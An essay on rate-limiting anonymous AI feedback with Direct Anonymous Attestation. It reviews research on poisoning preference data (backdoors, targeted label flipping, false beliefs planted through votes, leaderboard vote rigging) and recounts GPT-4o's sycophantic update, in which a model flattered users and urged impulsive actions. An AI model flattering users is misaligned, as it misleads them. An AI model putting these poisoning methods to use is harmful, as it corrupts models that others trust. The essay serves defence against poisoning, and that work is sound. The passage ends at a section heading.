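# Rate limits for anonymous raters: can k-times anonymous authentication stop the poisoning of AI training feedback?

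## Anonymous feedback, poisoning and the idea of a quota

K-times anonymous authentication is a family of cryptographic methods that let a member of a group prove membership up to k times without revealing which member they are. Direct Anonymous Attestation, a technique for authenticating trusted computers without identifying them, can do a similar job. With either, a service operator can cap how much each person sends while learning nothing about who sent it. *Preventing Attacks on Anonymous Data Collection* (Catarineu, Claßen and colleagues, 2018) describes such a cap in a working system that collected data from a few million users.

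AI developers face a similar problem when they collect feedback. They train chat models partly on judgements from large numbers of people about which answers are better. Anyone who can submit many judgements can try to poison the model, which means submitting training data chosen to make it behave as the attacker wants. Limiting submissions per person is the obvious defence, but enforcing a limit usually means keeping track of who sent what. No one seems to have published a trial of an anonymous limit on this kind of data, so the case for one has to rely on related systems and worked examples.

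### How a comparison changes a model

AI training feedback starts with preference labels. To give one, a rater reads a prompt and two answers and marks the better answer, or reads a single answer and presses thumbs up or thumbs down. A rater may be a person or a program posing as one. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* explains that people are asked to compare answers because telling a good answer from a bad one is far easier than writing a good one. The preferred answer only has to be better than the other one shown, so a model can learn something even from a label on two wrong answers. Some interfaces offer a scale of five or eight steps between the two answers, though developers usually reduce the result to a single bit before training.

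The older way of using labels relies on a reward model, a separate model that takes in a prompt and an answer and returns a score. Developers fit it with the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical rule from 1952 in which the gap between two answers' scores determines the chance that a rater prefers one to the other. Equal scores mean even odds, a gap of one point means about 73%, and a gap of two means about 88%. Training adjusts the scores until the predicted chances fit the raters' choices. The developer then has the chat model write new answers, scores them with the reward model, and adjusts the chat model to make high-scoring answers more likely. Because people never see most of those answers, a modest number of labels affects many answers that no one has rated, which makes the method useful to developers and the labels worth poisoning.

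Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) does not use a reward model. *Preference Packing* (2026) describes it as training the chat model directly on the labels, raising the probability of the preferred answer to a prompt and lowering that of the rejected one. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026) calls it a widely used alternative that saves computation by merging the two steps. A related method, Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), learns from thumbs votes, which rate one answer without comparing it to another. All of these methods shift the model towards the kind of answer that raters score highly.

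Such votes can matter even without an attack, as OpenAI learned in April 2025. It released an update to GPT-4o, then a model in ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it three days later because the new version flattered users, validated their doubts and urged impulsive actions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update had added thumbs-up and thumbs-down data as an extra reward signal. The company's early assessment was that several changes had combined to cause the shift, and that user feedback had likely amplified it, since such feedback can favour agreeable answers.

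### Who the raters are, and why some should be anonymous

Paid annotators supply much of the feedback. Developers buy labels from data companies such as Scale AI, and Lambert puts the price of a smaller contract at about $500,000, with deliveries over about six weeks. Mercor, a newer company that hires professionals to produce training data, reports that about 30,000 of them work on its platform each week, according to 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), a Chinese feature on people who train AI systems. Ordinary users also supply labels when they choose between two ChatGPT answers or click thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Visitors to Arena, a public site formerly called Chatbot Arena, compare answers from competing models. Lambert, in *On “Preferences” and Preference Data*, reports that Arena's business reached annualized revenue of about $100 million in 2026. Some companies use these votes only to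 compare models, not to train them, and outsiders can seldom tell because developers publish so little about how they collect preference data.

A label can reveal more than a user's opinion of a response. On the consumer versions of Claude, clicking thumbs up or thumbs down stores the entire conversation for up to five years, and Anthropic may train models on it, according to the company's *Is my data used for model training?*. Anthropic removes the user ID before using the feedback and does not combine the feedback with the user's other conversations. This is a sensible practice, but users must rely on the company to follow it, because the link between person and vote exists until the company removes it. The stored conversations can also be intimate. OpenAI remarked in its account of the GPT-4o episode that people had come to use ChatGPT for deeply personal advice.

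Some raters will worry about the state. OpenAI made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter of 2026, though Rijo (2026) points out in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* that the figure came with no baseline for comparison. It covers ChatGPT users in general, not raters specifically, but someone asked to judge answers about their own government may not make that distinction.

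For paid raters, the more immediate worry is the company that pays them. The former content marketer at the centre of the 凤凰网 feature asked for a pseudonym because she feared retaliation, as did most of the workers in it. Her offer from Mercor required a background check and monitoring software on her computer. In October 2026, the privacy group noyb filed five complaints in four European countries over tracking and identity checks on Outlier, Scale AI's platform for this kind of work. Scale AI rejected the allegations, saying it discloses its practices and contributors agree to them. Regulators have not established wrongdoing (Popular AI, 2026, *The people training AI say they're being surveilled*).

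Linking a person's records in a single profile creates another privacy risk. Catarineu and colleagues illustrate it with three GPS positions: a home, a workplace and a kindergarten. Each is harmless alone, but together they may identify a person and expose the rest of that person's movements. Once a company holds linked records, a hacker can steal them, an employee can misuse them, a government can subpoena them, and the company can sell them if it goes bankrupt. Preference labels plausibly carry the same risk. Two thousand choices by the same person would give a fairly accurate picture of their politics, health and temper, even though a single choice between two answers about abortion law reveals little.

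Pseudonyms do not solve this. In *AVeCQ*, a design for anonymous crowd work, Damle, Chatzopoulos and colleagues (2023) observe that whoever sets the tasks can build a detailed profile around a pseudonym and may recognise the worker from the answers alone. They ask for the stronger property of unlinkability, which means nobody can tell whether two submissions came from the same rater.

### What the collector loses

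Suppose that 1,000 honest raters send five labels each in a day, and one attacker runs a script that sends 5,000 more. The collector can easily spot the attacker if every label carries an account number, because one account will have sent a thousand times as many labels as any other. But if the labels are unlinkable, the collector can't tell how many people sent the 10,000 labels, half of which are poisoned.

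Reading the labels more closely will not help much, because honest raters often disagree and a single hostile vote looks like another difference of taste. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook treatment, gives the example of a detailed answer that one user prefers and another finds too wordy. Training on pooled labels also doesn't correct for how many votes each rater casts. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) proves, for a formal model of such training, that the labels affect the outcome only through how often each answer wins on each question. A rater who votes more often therefore has more influence on those frequencies.

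Without links between labels, collectors also lose a method of quality control. When Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) removed annotators whose answers were highly inconsistent in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, the majority verdict on what counted as harmful flipped for 18.6% of prompts. That check requires knowing which answers came from the same person. A collector whose raters have nothing to fear may reasonably choose to keep the links.

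A quota restores part of what the collector lost to anonymity, by limiting how many labels each rater can contribute. Each rater may send k unlinkable labels in a period, such as a day, and the collector can detect and drop any beyond the k-th. If k is 20, the collector accepts only 20 of the attacker's 5,000 labels, out of 5,020 accepted in total. The poison share, which is the attacker's share of all accepted labels, falls from 50% to 0.4%.

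*ZebraLancer* (Lu, Tang and Wang, 2018) is the nearest precedent in crowd work. It let anonymous workers annotate images and made any extra answer to the same task linkable, so that the system could discard it. Lu, Tang and Wang ran it on an Ethereum test network. *Anonymous Rate-Limited Credentials Cryptography* (Yun and Wood, 2026), a draft specification by two Apple engineers, defines credentials that a client can present a fixed number of times without anyone being able to link the presentations to each other.

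### One label from enrolment to acceptance

Three parties take part. The issuer decides who may rate and gives each rater a credential. The rater sends labels to the collector, which checks them and passes the good ones on to training. One company can be both issuer and collector, and the design should protect the rater even then.

A rater with a quota of 20 labels a day first enrols by proving her identity to the issuer, perhaps with a phone number or an identity document, so she is not anonymous at this stage. She receives a credential, a piece of secret data that stays on her device. *Anonymous credentials an illustrated primer* (2026) compares this to a club where the doorman checks a visitor's ID and hands over a plain wristband, and the bartender afterwards looks only at the wristband. Unlike a wristband, digital data is easy to copy, so if all credentials were identical, many bots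 could use a single stolen one. Her credential therefore contains its own secret and comes with 20 numbered slots for each day.

The rater compares two answers and labels the one on the right as better. Her software picks one of her unused slots for the day at random and computes a tag, a random-looking value that repeats only if the same credential uses the same slot again. It adds a zero-knowledge proof, which shows the collector that the tag comes from some valid credential and reveals nothing else. It then sends the label, tag and proof through an anonymising network such as Tor, so that her internet address does not identify her.

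The collector checks that the message has the right form, that the proof is valid, that the slot is one of today's twenty, and that the tag is new. If all four checks pass, it stores the tag and sends the label on to training. Otherwise, it discards the label.

Her software stops after 20 labels. If she tampers with it to send a twenty-first, she has no unused slot left, so the new tag must match one already on the collector's list, and the collector discards the label. The collector learns that one credential tried to use a slot twice, but not whose credential it was or which of the day's other labels are hers. The slots reset the next day.

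### The attacker

Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Hypnosis*, describe the kind of attacker such a system must face. This person has an ordinary account, writes prompts and votes on the answers. Because the model composes the answers, the attacker can steer it towards a false statement and vote for answers that make it, but cannot write the statement into the training data directly. The interface allows every one of these steps, so the system cannot identify the attacker by looking for rule-breaking until the quota runs out.

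The attacker may also hold several credentials by buying them, borrowing them or enrolling under false names, which security researchers call a Sybil attack. Where enrolment is open, feedback from these identities can far outnumber genuine feedback. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026) examined public registries for rating AI agents and flagged more than 90% of the feedback in several categories as Sybil activity. The attacker may have a language model cast the votes as well, which makes it easy to produce thousands of labels that read like the work of a careful person.

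The attacker has no access to the training systems. A quota can't stop an employee who can edit stored labels or replace the reward model, because the employee doesn't need a credential to do so.

### Three claims that can fail separately

The claims that a system has an anonymous quota, that it is private, and that it is safe each need different evidence.

The narrowest claim is that the quota holds, meaning that no credential gets more than k labels accepted in a period. This depends on cryptography and careful programming, and designers can prove much of it mathematically. But the proof covers only credentials, so a person with ten of them has ten quotas.

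Raters' anonymity has to hold against a different opponent, the collector, who may be working with the issuer. Lu and colleagues therefore require it to hold even when an adversary controls the task-setter, the platform and the registration authority. Cryptography can keep the tags from identifying a rater, but it can't remove identifying details from the text. Catarineu and colleagues assume that the records contain nothing that identifies or links their senders. That is reasonable for a choice between two answers the collector supplied, but much less so for a thumbs-up attached to a user's own conversation.

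The third claim, that the model is protected, is the purpose of the system and the hardest of the three to establish. A quota limits how many labels an attacker can submit, but it doesn't make those labels honest. Catarineu and colleagues acknowledge that a malicious user of their example location service can still report a false position, though at most once every five minutes. In the example with 1,000 honest raters, an attacker with 100 credentials could submit 2,000 labels a day without breaking any rules, which would raise the poisoned share from 0.4% back to 29%. Even 0.4% is safe only if a model can tolerate that many bad labels, and Hillel and colleagues found that a few hundred interactions could be enough to train a false claim into a model.

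## How many bad labels it takes to change a model

A quota of 20 labels a day is very useful against an attacker who needs 20,000 bad labels to change a model, but useless against one who needs only 20. Researchers have reported successful attacks with about a hundred labels and weak ones with several thousand. Much of the difference comes from how much access they give the attacker. In many papers the attacker can read the whole training set and pick which labels to reverse, while an ordinary user can only write prompts and vote. Researchers also measure success differently. Some count a damaged reward model, or a wrong pick between two printed options, but neither always leads to a wrong answer in conversation.

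### One user with a vote

Hillel and colleagues, the MIT group whose attacker has only an ordinary account, simulated a chatbot's feedback system on open models, mainly the seven-billion-parameter Zephyr-7B-beta. Their standard training set held 2,000 rated answers. The attacker supplied 200 (10%), and the other 1,800 came from UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset that stood in for honest users. The researchers trained the model with KTO, which learns from thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes.

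In one attack, the user tried to convince the model that an imaginary animal called a wag exists. Before training, the model chose the false statement over the true one in 5% of two-option questions. Afterwards it did so in 51% or 65%, depending on how the user worded the prompts. A similar attack with fake financial news raised the rate of false choices from 34% to about 81%. A third attack favoured code with a security flaw, after which the model chose the flawed version in 53% of two-option questions. Scores on a short test of general knowledge hardly changed, so a developer who ran only routine tests would probably have missed all three attacks.

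Limiting the attacker to votes weakened the attack. When the researchers wrote the false examples directly into the training data, the model chose the falsehood 97% of the time.

The effect was much weaker when the researchers asked open questions, as people normally do with a chatbot. When asked what a wag was, the model still gave its original answer even after the attacker had supplied 2,000 of 5,000 labels. With 5,000 bad labels out of 10,000, it gave poisoned answers 16% of the time. Insecure code was easier to induce, and after 200 bad labels the flaw appeared in 60% of the programs the model wrote. Hillel and colleagues suggest that strengthening a habit the model already has is easier than teaching it a new fact. If they are right, the number of bad labels an attacker needs depends on the target, and collectors should worry more about attacks that strengthen existing habits than about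 those that teach false facts.

The training method also mattered. With the same 200 bad labels but DPO instead of KTO, the false statement appeared in answers to about 11% of two-option questions and 5% of open ones. Hillel and colleagues call this comparable to the KTO result, but 11% is far below KTO's 65%. The DPO result does show that the attack isn't limited to one method.

### Choosing which labels to reverse

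Most other work gives the attacker more power. In a label-flipping attack, the attacker reverses the verdicts on some existing comparisons. Early results suggested that very few reversals were needed. Rando and Tramèr, in *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback* (2023), studied a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when a prompt contains the attacker's chosen trigger. Mislabelling 0.5% of the data made a reward model much worse at judging harmful answers containing the trigger, but the chat model itself misbehaved only when about 5% was mislabelled. In the most extreme case in *Preference Poisoning Attacks on Reward Model Learning* (2024), an attack succeeded every time with 0.3% of the data poisoned. The models in these papers are now several generations old, so the percentages are not a reliable guide to current models.

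A newer experiment shows that the damage depends heavily on which labels the attacker reverses. In *SAFER*, Shi, Xie and colleagues (2026) trained reward models on about 102,000 safety comparisons, using the one- and three-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.2. They identified features inside a trained reward model that were linked to safe and unsafe answers, and used them to rank every comparison by how strongly it taught safety. Reversing the top 0.5%, about 510 labels, cut the smaller model's score on a standard safety test from 92.3 to 83.1. Reversing the top 5% cut it to 71.8. The model's score for ordinary chat stayed at about 90, so the damage would be hard to notice in ordinary chat.

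Flipping labels at random barely affected safety. When Shi and colleagues reversed a random 5% of the labels, about 5,100 of them, the smaller model's safety score was 92.8, slightly higher than before the flips. Flipping about 500 well-chosen labels did far more harm than flipping ten times as many at random. But to choose them, the attacker needed the whole dataset, a reward model trained on it, and the ability to change any label. An anonymous rater who judges whatever pairs the collector sends has none of these. The experiment also tested only the reward model and didn't train a chat model on its scores.

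In *Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment*, Kusaka, Saito and colleagues (2025) started with an existing attack that flips 5% of labels to make a model write longer answers, and looked for a smaller set of flips with the same effect. Their method treats the reward model as a weighted sum of an answer's features. Each comparison contributes the difference between the features of its two answers, and the labels affect training only through the total of those differences. Two sets of flips that change the total by the same amount therefore produce the same reward model, so the attacker can use the smaller set.

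Let ζ₀ be the list of label changes in the original attack, and let Φ be the table of feature differences, with one column for each comparison. The attacker looks for the shortest list of changes ζ for which Φζ = Φζ₀. When there are many more comparisons than features, many lists satisfy the equation, and some are much shorter than the original. There is usually no shorter list when there are fewer comparisons than features.

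The tests followed that pattern. On a dataset of 160,800 comparisons, the method needed 20% to 30% fewer flips, or 5,600 to 6,400 instead of about 8,000. On a dataset of 73,907 the reduction was 8% to 13%, and on one of 3,820 there was none. The attack with fewer flips was also sometimes weaker. On the largest dataset, it made Llama-2-13b's answers 127% longer on average, compared with 163% for the original attack. Kusaka and colleagues describe their attacker as a dishonest annotator but assume the annotator can see everybody's labels. Even with that advantage, the attack on the largest dataset took thousands of flips.

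### Results that point the other way

Other work suggests that an attacker may need to supply a large part of the dataset. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (Yang, Xu and Lai, 2026) cites a 2025 proof by Nika and colleagues that an attacker who misleads the training by adding comparisons must add a number that grows in proportion to the original dataset. If there were twice as many honest labels, the attacker would need about twice as many bad ones.

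Yang, Xu and Lai derive a similar limit for flipped labels. They study DPO with a simplified model in which each answer's probability depends on a weighted sum of its features. Every label pushes the weights in some direction, and training stops where the pushes cancel. To make training stop at a different point, an attacker has to cancel the honest labels' total push at that point, which has size G. Flipping one label changes the total push by a fixed amount of at most 2β, where β is a DPO setting, so the attacker needs at least G/(2β) flips. If β is 1 and G is 1,000, the attacker has to flip at least 500 labels.

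G is a sum over all the honest labels, so doubling their number without changing their mix roughly doubles both G and the minimum number of flips. The same paper gives conditions under which no set of K flips can reach a particular target. A collector with a simple enough model could use these conditions to check whether a proposed quota is low enough, but would have to guess the attacker's target.

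The paper also reports successful attacks that flipped 7 of 50 labels and 10 of 401. In these experiments, the researchers picked a set of flips in advance, worked out its effect, and tested whether their algorithms could find the set again. Because this tests the algorithms, the results provide little evidence about chat models and don't show that ten labels can redirect a large system.

*Robust Direct Preference Optimization Under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (Yang, Xu and Lai, 2026), a later paper by the same three researchers, measured the effect of reversing different shares of the labels. It used 6,000 comparisons from each of three public datasets and an attacker who saw all the data and tried to push the model in the opposite direction from honest training. With 5% of labels reversed, or 300, the attack fell about 70% short of the push it needed. With 30% reversed, or 1,800, it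 fell only 10% to 17% short. The distance between the poisoned model and the honest one grew seven- or eightfold, so the damage rose roughly in proportion to the number of flips, with no sudden jump. Choosing which labels to flip made the attack stronger here too. In a larger test with 48,000 flips among 160,000 labels, a targeted attack moved the model about seven times as far as random flips. All of these tests used simple models built on fixed numerical summaries of the text, so the percentages may not hold for a full language model.

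Experiments from October 2026 on real language models found that DPO can resist poisoning even when a fairly large share of the data is poisoned. Wu, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks*, gave the attacker control of a dataset that a developer adopts to improve a test score, and the attacker hid a backdoor in part of it. With supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to reproduce example answers, the backdoor worked on 82% to 100% of new prompts when the attacker poisoned 2% to 10% of the examples. With DPO, it worked on at most 30% when the attacker poisoned 10% of the pairs.

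Wu and colleagues found that the models had learned the poisoned preferences, but their new answers only partly reflected them. This is probably because DPO only has to make the preferred answer more probable relative to the rejected one. The preferred answer can still be too improbable for the model to write. Fine-tuning raises the probability of the attacker's answer directly. The researchers ran each configuration once, so chance may explain some of the gap.

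Other work also finds that small amounts of poisoned data can change a model during fine-tuning. Abbas, Awad and Tajeddine (2025), in *Can Small-Scale Data Poisoning Exacerbate Dialect-Linked Biases in Large Language Models?*, added toxic replies to prompts in African American Vernacular English. Poisoning 1% of a set of about 4,000 examples made a small Llama model markedly more toxic towards prompts in that dialect. They also describe a 2023 attack in which about 100 examples made a model fail whenever a chosen name appeared. In both cases the attacker wrote the answers, which a rater who only votes cannot do, so neither number should be used as an estimate for preference labels.

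Still, DPO is not reliable protection. *DPOison-VL* (2026) describes an attack that poisoned 8% of the preference data for Qwen3-VL-2B, a small model that handles images and text. In at least two of the three tasks, the attack was working strongly by the second pass through the data, and further training did not remove it. The model stayed accurate on ordinary inputs throughout. Together with the result from Wu and colleagues, this suggests that the task and the attacker's choice of pairs matter a good deal, and that a collector can't judge safety from the training method alone.

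Some training has no preference labels to poison. *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) points to Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) with a fixed rule that scores the model's answers, for example by checking whether a sum is right. Outside raters can't influence those scores. The method can still fail if untrusted computers generate the answers. Developers also can't write a rule for whether advice is kind or an essay is dull, so for those judgements they still need raters, or a model trained on raters' judgements.

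### Does the share matter, or the number?

A quota's effect depends heavily on whether harm grows with the attacker's share of the labels or with the number of labels the attacker sends. In the earlier example, 1,000 honest raters send 5,000 labels a day and each credential allows 20. If the share matters, an attacker with one credential never supplies more than 0.4% of the labels, however long the attack lasts, because honest labels accumulate too. Supplying 5% would take 14 credentials, or 132 if there were ten times as many honest raters.

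If the number of bad labels matters, the same quota gives much less protection. An attacker with one credential can submit 100 labels in five days and 200 in ten, or 600 if the collector trains on a month of feedback. Recruiting more honest raters doesn't reduce these numbers. The collector would have to limit how many labels one credential can contribute to a whole training run, because a daily limit only delays the attacker.

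Hillel and colleagues offer the best evidence that the number of bad labels matters. They kept the number of fake news labels fixed and added more honest ones. With 100 bad labels among 10,000 honest ones, a share of 1%, the model still chose the false headline in 73% of two-option questions, compared with 34% without an attack. They suggest that honest labels about other subjects fail to cancel the attack because they push the model in unrelated directions, while the bad labels all push it the same way.

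Hillel and colleagues also point to a study of pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of text before anyone rates its answers. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (October 2025), Souly, Rando and colleagues planted documents that taught models to respond to a trigger with gibberish. The number of documents needed hardly changed with model size, and about 250 were enough for models ranging from 600 million to 13 billion parameters. The largest model trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, so the planted documents made up a much smaller share of its training data.

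There are good reasons to doubt that the figure of 250 also applies to preference labels. A poisoned document contains the exact text that the attacker wants the model to learn, whereas a vote carries one bit of information about an answer that the model wrote. The trigger was also a phrase that ordinary documents never use, so no clean text taught the model a different response to it. Many attacks on preferences target qualities that honest raters judge all the time, such as whether an answer is safe or too long, so honest labels counteract the attacker's. Preference datasets are also much smaller. In the example above, 250 labels would be 5% of a day's supply, and at that size it is hard to tell whether the number of bad labels matters or their share. Souly and colleagues did see the same pattern in fine-tuning, which weakens the objection about size, but there too the attacker wrote the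 text.

The proofs and the fake news experiment can be reconciled. The limit from Yang, Xu and Lai grows with the dataset because honest labels counteract the change. If no honest label concerns the attacker's subject, adding more of them does little to counteract the attack, and a fixed number of bad labels on that subject could be enough. If so, an attacker needs a certain share of all labels to make a broad change, such as making a model less careful or more long-winded, but only a certain number to make a narrow one, such as adding a false claim about a company that few people ask about. This is an inference, and the evidence for the narrow case is thin. It comes from a model with seven billion parameters and questions with only two possible answers, and the same kind of attack mostly failed when the questions were open-ended. But a collector that plans only for the share of bad labels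 would still be exposed to the narrow attack, which a patient person with a single credential can carry out.

### Rigging votes on a public leaderboard

Public comparison sites provide evidence from outside the training laboratory. Arena ranks models by fitting the Bradley-Terry rule to its visitors' votes, much as a developer fits a reward model. In January 2025, two groups estimated how many votes it would take to rig the ranking. Min, Pang and colleagues, in *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (2025), used about 1.7 million past votes and found that hundreds of new ones could move a model up. Huang, Nasr and colleagues, in *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025), used an offline copy of the site and estimated that it would take about a thousand votes. Both figures are less than 0.1% of the 1.7 million past votes.

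Arena hides the models' names until a visitor has voted, which ought to stop people from favouring one of them. But Huang and colleagues could tell which model had written an answer more than 95% of the time. Because each model's score depends on the others' scores, Min and colleagues could also help their chosen model by voting on matches between other models, without waiting for it to come up.

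When the two papers appeared, the site already had bot protection, limits on how fast people could vote, and ways to spot malicious users. Its operators were adding logins and tests to tell people from programs. The estimates are therefore a rough guide to the number of votes needed, and cheating may well take more in 2026. The rewards may also be greater, now that Arena is a sizeable business.

A leaderboard rank is easier to change than a model's behaviour. Neighbouring models often have nearly equal scores, so a tiny change can swap their places, while the same change in a reward model might never affect an answer. Even so, the leaderboard suggests that a large pool of honest votes may not be enough protection. With a quota of 20 votes a day, one credential can cast a thousand votes in 50 days, and 50 credentials can cast them in one day.

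### Attack goals compared

The table gives the number of labels each attack used, which is not always the smallest number that would have worked.

| Attack goal | Bad labels and effect | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Make a model accept an imaginary animal | 200 of 2,000; false choice rose from 5% to as much as 65% | Ordinary user with prompts and votes; two-option questions; KTO (Hillel and colleagues) |
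| Make a model accept fake financial news | 100 added to 10,000 honest labels; false choice rose from 34% to 73% | Same attacker, questions and training method |
| Make a model write insecure code | 200 of 2,000; flaw in 60% of programs | Same attacker and training method; open-ended tasks |
| Make a model state a false claim unprompted by options | 5,000 of 10,000; 16% of answers | Same attacker and training method; open questions |
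| Make a reward model worse at judging safety | About 510 of 102,000; score fell from 92.3 to 83.1 | Attacker ranks all the data and can reverse any label (Shi and colleagues) |
| Make a model write longer answers | About 5,600 to 6,400 of 160,800 | Attacker sees all labels and picks which to reverse; DPO (Kusaka and colleagues) |
| Reverse the direction of honest training | 300 of 6,000 fell far short; 1,800 came close | Attacker sees all the data; simplified model; DPO (Yang and colleagues) |
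| Plant a backdoor in a language model | 10% of pairs; success rate of at most 30% | Attacker supplies the dataset; DPO; one run per configuration (Wu and colleagues) |
| Make an image-and-text model give a chosen answer | 8% of pairs; strong effect by the second pass | Small model; DPO (*DPOison-VL*) |
| Raise a model's place on a public leaderboard | Hundreds to about 1,000 votes, against a record of about 1.7 million | Simulations from early 2025; changes a ranking and no model (Min and colleagues; Huang and colleagues) |

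## Linking excess submissions with Direct Anonymous Attestation

Most of these attacks become slower or more expensive if each credential can submit only a limited number of labels. To enforce the limit without accounts, a collector has to detect when one credential uses the same slot twice. Direct Anonymous Attestation (DAA) makes this possible. Ernie Brickell, Jan Camenisch and Liqun Chen originally designed it in 2004 to let a computer prove that it contained a genuine security chip without revealing which one.

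### A scheme for security chips

The chip is a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), which keeps secret keys out of reach of the computer's other software. Camenisch (2007), in *Direct Anonymous Attestation Explained*, describes simpler ways for a chip to prove that it is genuine, and why they fail. If each chip signs messages with its own key, anyone can link its signatures and track its owner. If all chips share one key, nobody can tell them apart, but a thief who extracts the key from one chip can publish it, and fakes then look like real chips. The industry's first solution relied on a trusted third party that knew every chip's permanent key and certified a temporary key for each transaction. This third party had to be available all the time, and it could identify a chip by comparing records with the company on the other side of the transaction.

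DAA needs a third party only at enrolment. The Trusted Computing Group adopted DAA for version 1.2 of its TPM standard. DAA is a kind of group signature, in which each member signs with a different secret key but a single public key checks all the signatures. Unlike other group signature schemes, DAA doesn't let a manager open a signature to find out who made it. It adds a tag that repeats if the same key signs twice under the same basename.

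Camenisch presents the tag as a way to catch stolen keys. If a thief copied one chip's key into a thousand fakes, a company would see the same tag many times and could refuse it past a threshold the company set for itself. A quota for raters can be stricter. An honest rater's software never repeats a tag, so the collector can drop any label whose tag has already appeared.

### Setup, Join, Sign, Verify and Link

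Catarineu and colleagues built a version of DAA that does not use the chip for Cliqz, a German browser and search-engine company. The user's software holds the secret key, and a separate long-lived key identifies the user at enrolment. For raters, the scheme's five operations would work as follows.

In Setup, the issuer picks two secret numbers, x and y, and publishes X = g₂ˣ and Y = g₂ʸ, where g₂ is a fixed public value. The calculations use an elliptic curve, on which raising a value to a power is easy but recovering the exponent from the result is infeasible.

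In Join, the rater's software picks a secret key s and sends the issuer Q = g₁ˢ, where g₁ is another fixed public value, along with a proof that it holds s. If the issuer accepts her, it picks a random value a and calculates b = aʸ, d = bˢ and c = (a × d)ˣ. It can calculate d from Q without learning s. The four values act as the issuer's signature on s, and together with s they make up her credential.

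In Sign, her software takes a label and a basename. It first disguises the credential by raising a, b, c and d to the same random power, which gives four new values that fit together in the same way but look unrelated to the old ones. It then calculates the tag H(basename)ˢ, where H is a hash function, a fixed procedure that turns any text into a random-looking value. Finally, it makes a zero-knowledge proof that the tag and the disguised credential use the same s. The label is an input to the proof, so nobody can later attach the proof to a different label.

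In Verify, the collector checks that proof and the four values. The collector uses a pairing, an operation available on certain elliptic curves, to confirm that the values fit the issuer's public X and Y without knowing x or y.

Link checks whether two valid signatures have the same tag. Running it on every pair of 5,000 labels would take about 12.5 million comparisons, so Catarineu and colleagues added an operation that extracts the tag from a signature. The collector can then look up each new tag in a stored list, which takes only 5,000 lookups.

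### The tag in small numbers

A small example using remainders after division by 23 shows how the tag works. Suppose the basename for today's slot 0 hashes to 2 and slot 1's hashes to 3. Suppose also that one rater's secret key is 7 and another's is 4.

| Secret key | Tag for slot 0 | Tag for slot 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 2⁷ = 128, remainder 13 | 3⁷ = 2,187, remainder 2 |
| 4 | 2⁴ = 16, remainder 16 | 3⁴ = 81, remainder 12 |

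If both raters use both slots, the collector receives the tags 13, 2, 16 and 12. These are all different, and the collector can't tell from them that 13 and 2 came from the same rater. If a second 13 arrives for slot 0, the collector knows that one credential has used that slot twice. It still doesn't know whose credential it is, or whether the same rater sent the 2 or the 12.

With numbers this small, anyone could find the key by trying every power of 2 until one gave 13. Real systems have about 10⁷⁶ possible keys, too many to try. Their privacy also depends on a stronger assumption, called decisional Diffie-Hellman, that nobody can tell whether two tags on different basenames share a key.

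The hash matters because related starting values would produce related tags. If the two basenames gave the starting values 2 and 4, the second tag would always be the square of the first, whatever the key. The rater with key 7 would send 13 and then 8, which is the remainder of 13². The collector could square every tag for slot 0 and look for the results among the tags for slot 1. With a good hash function, nobody knows of any such relationship between the starting values.

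The same numbers can illustrate the proof. To show that she knows which power of 2 gives 13 without revealing that it is 7, the rater's software picks a random number, say 5, and calculates 2⁵, which leaves 9. It hashes the 9 with the label and the other public values to get a challenge, say 3. Its response is 5 − 3 × 7 = −16, which counts as 6 because powers of 2 repeat every 11 steps here. The collector calculates 2⁶ × 13³ and gets 9 again, so the proof is valid. The response doesn't reveal the key because the random 5 hides it. Someone who knew the challenge in advance could fake the numbers, so it comes from a hash that includes the 9. The software repeats the calculation on the disguised credential with the same random number, challenge and response, which works only if the key is the same in both places.

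### Flaws and repairs

The original scheme had a privacy flaw that matters for any company that is both issuer and collector. At enrolment, the chip sent the issuer a tag based on the issuer's own basename. Smyth, Ryan and Chen (2015), in *Formal analysis of privacy in Direct Anonymous Attestation schemes*, point out that the chip would produce the same tag again if the company later used that basename when checking signatures. In the small example, the issuer would have 13 on file next to the rater's name and could link any label that arrived with a 13 to her. An eavesdropper who had watched her enrol could make the same match.

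The 2004 scheme put a 0 in front of the basename before hashing it, both at enrolment and when signing. Smyth and colleagues repaired the scheme by changing the 0 to a 1 for signing. An automated checker then confirmed that the repaired protocol was private, assuming the underlying cryptography was perfect. The same three researchers had warned in *Direct Anonymous Attestation (DAA)* (2007) that corrupt administrators could break the scheme's privacy. The Cliqz version avoids the problem because the value a user sends at enrolment comes from the fixed g₁ rather than a hashed basename.

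The next generation of chips, TPM 2.0, had a different weakness. The chip would take any value its host computer supplied and raise it to the power of its secret key. Camenisch, Chen and colleagues explain in *One TPM to Bind Them All* that the results leak information about the key. On one common type of curve, the leak could reduce the security level from 128 bits to 85, which makes finding the key nearly nine trillion times easier. An intruder who took over the computer could also test whether its chip had made old anonymous signatures. Other researchers had already pointed out this leak and a mistake in a published security proof, but their proposed fixes caused new problems. Camenisch and colleagues changed the design so that the chip applies its key only to its own fixed value or the output of a hash function. The Trusted Computing Group had adopted some of their changes by the time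 they published. Software for raters should likewise never calculate a tag from a raw value that the collector supplies.

In *Anonymous attestation with user-controlled linkability*, Bernhard, Fuchsbauer and colleagues showed that insecure protocols could satisfy earlier definitions of security for Direct Anonymous Attestation. Cliqz based its system on a later design, from 2015. The way Cliqz uses basenames does not meet the usual definition of unlinkability, because the collector can see the slot numbers. Catarineu and colleagues consider this leak harmless when there are tens of thousands of users.

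### Where DAA survives in 2026
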